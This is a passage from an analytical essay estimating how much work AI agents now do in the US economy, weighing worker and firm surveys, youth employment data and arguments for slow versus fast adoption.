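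Anthropic reports a larger experiment, according to Hindustan Times, in which one engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design an operating system. The model coordinated over 1,000 agents for eight days and produced a working prototype with its own drivers, windows and login screen. If 1,000 agents ran without a break, they worked 192,000 hours, about as many as 107 people work in a year. Nobody knows whether a human team would have needed 107 years of work or a tenth of that, so the experiment shows that AI can complete some very large projects but not how many workers the agents replaced.

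### How many people and firms use AI

Employers can also give work to AI before it performs as well as an employee, or wait until long after it does. In August 2026, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos published a survey of 1,106 employed US adults. One in five said AI now does work they once handed to a coworker or contractor. This finding is more relevant here than general figures on AI use, because it concerns work that would otherwise have gone to another person.

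It is unclear how much work this amounts to. If each of those workers gives AI one hour's worth of work a week, the total is 0.5% of all working hours, or the equivalent of 800,000 full-time workers in a workforce of 160 million. If each gives it a full day's work, the total is 4%, or 6.4 million workers. Even the lower figure is eight times the 100,000 at the start of Barak's decade, provided that people don't spend most of the saved time checking the AI's work. The coworkers who used to do this work may now be doing something else.

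An earlier survey by the same two organisations suggests the lower figure is more accurate. InfoCom's *Ένας στους πέντε εργαζόμενους αναφέρει αντικατάσταση εργασιών από την AI* (2026), a Greek news report, describes the results from 2,000 adults surveyed in March. Half had used AI in the previous week, but 62.5% of respondents had done only one or two quick tasks with it on their busiest day. About 6% were heavy users. Since most users do so little with AI, counting users greatly overstates how much AI contributes.

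The Census Bureau asks firms instead of workers. On the same question, the share of US firms that use AI rose from about 18% to about 22% in eight months. If that pace continued, the number of firms using AI would grow about 1.35-fold a year. Barak's claim requires the number of virtual workers to grow 2.1-fold a year from 100,000, so the average amount of AI work per firm using AI would have to grow about 1.55-fold a year. The Census figure can't show whether it does, because a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its menu and a bank that processes every loan application with agents each count as one firm.

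The two kinds of survey can also give different results for the same office. According to InfoCom, about half of the people who use AI for work rely on free versions or their own subscriptions. Their managers may not know this, and would then report that the firm doesn't use AI.

### Jobs for young workers

If AI were replacing many workers, employment should eventually fall in the jobs it can do. The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen look for this effect among young workers. In an August 2026 update, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement across the workforce.

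A large gap for one group can amount to a small share of all jobs. If young workers in the most exposed occupations make up 2% of all employment, closing a 19% gap would take about 750,000 more jobs, or half a per cent of the total. The pattern fits Ide and Talamàs's basic agents, which compete with less knowledgeable staff and leave senior staff better off. It could also arise because employers stopped hiring juniors in the hope that AI would soon do their work, or because they had hired too many earlier.

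Employment figures can also understate AI's contribution. AI can supply most worker equivalents without anyone losing a job, as in the made-up economy at the beginning, so even a perfect estimate of the jobs lost to AI would not measure how much work it does.

### What a direct measure would need

A direct measure would start with a representative sample of jobs and record how long people spend on each task. For the tasks that involve AI, it would need four more facts:

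- how long the accepted results would have taken a person without AI
- how much time people spent instructing AI and checking and correcting its work
- whether AI did the task alone or helped someone do it
- whether anybody would have done the task if AI hadn't been available

Suppose a firm's staff work 1,000 hours a week, and AI produces results that would have taken people 300 hours. The firm rejects a third of them, which leaves 200 hours' worth. If people spend 60 hours checking and correcting the AI's results, they have 940 hours for other work, and the firm gets 1,140 hours' worth of work. AI has added 140 hours, or 12% of the total. An estimate based on everything the AI produced would put AI's share at 23%, and a survey of firms would record only that the firm uses AI.

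AI companies can count the tokens their customers use but seldom learn whether the results were good, while employers know which results they kept and rarely record the time saved. Anthropic has tried to measure its own AI research in more detail, and rates Claude as leading 26% of that work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and few employers are as well placed to use AI as an AI company is.

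Repeating a measure of this kind every year would provide the annual counts needed to test Barak's claim. Including questions about tasks that no longer exist could also separate the share of today's tasks from worker equivalents, two quantities that current surveys mix together.

### The case for decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy, as earlier general technologies did. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. Faster progress in methods, such as a shorter doubling time for METR's horizons, speeds up that last process only slightly.

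Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electrification hardly raised productivity. Factory owners at first gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they had rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers, which they had to learn by trial and error.

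Narayanan and Kapoor also expect caution to slow adoption where mistakes can kill. They cite a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which did well in its developer's tests. In real hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. They also note that many people can use AI without using it for much of their work. In a 2024 survey, 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

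If they are right, Barak's claim fails even if AI's abilities grow as he expects. If AI can do 80% of all work ten years from now, it will do most of the work in the economy only if employers use it for more than 62.5% of the work it can do. No general technology in their account reached that level of use so quickly.

### The case for faster use

Virtual workers differ from electric motors in two ways that should speed up their spread. First, a firm needs little new equipment to use them. The chips are in another company's data centre, and an agent can work with the same email, files and programs as the staff. A factory that wanted electric power had to buy motors and sometimes put up a new building.

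AI systems also improve centrally. An electric motor bought in 1900 was no better in 1910, and its owner had to pay for a new one to get any improvement. When an AI company releases a better model, all its customers can switch within days, including those who gave up on the previous one. Adoption can therefore jump when a model becomes good enough for a task, as it did with Epoch AI's charts. The software firm that He and colleagues studied doubled its developers' output of merged changes within a year of being told to, although studies of coding also show that review and release can limit the benefit.

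Free and personal accounts also help, because workers can start using AI without waiting for their employer to buy it. But the same surveys show that most people use it for a few quick tasks, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. Handing a whole insurance claims department over to AI requires reorganisation that writing an email with a chatbot does not, and somebody still has to answer to the customer and the regulator when a claim goes wrong.

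The Census figures fit neither a sudden takeover nor a wait of many decades. Korinek and colleagues estimate that people use AI for 10% of the work it could affect. If the odds of use grew as fast as they recently have among firms, that figure would reach 50% in about six years. This calculation applies a growth rate for the number of firms using AI to the amount of work done with it, so the true time could easily be half or double that.

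How closely the adoption of AI follows the history of electricity probably depends on how capable the AI is. If an agent can do only some of the tasks in a job, the employer has to split the job up, decide who checks what, and retrain the remaining workers. Factories took decades to make that kind of change. An agent that could do the entire job would need no more reorganisation than a new remote employee does, and employers already know how to hire remote employees. In Epoch AI's tests, the models of late 2026 could do only part of the work of a research job. Once models can do all of the work in some jobs, it will become clearer whether employers can move as fast as the software allows.
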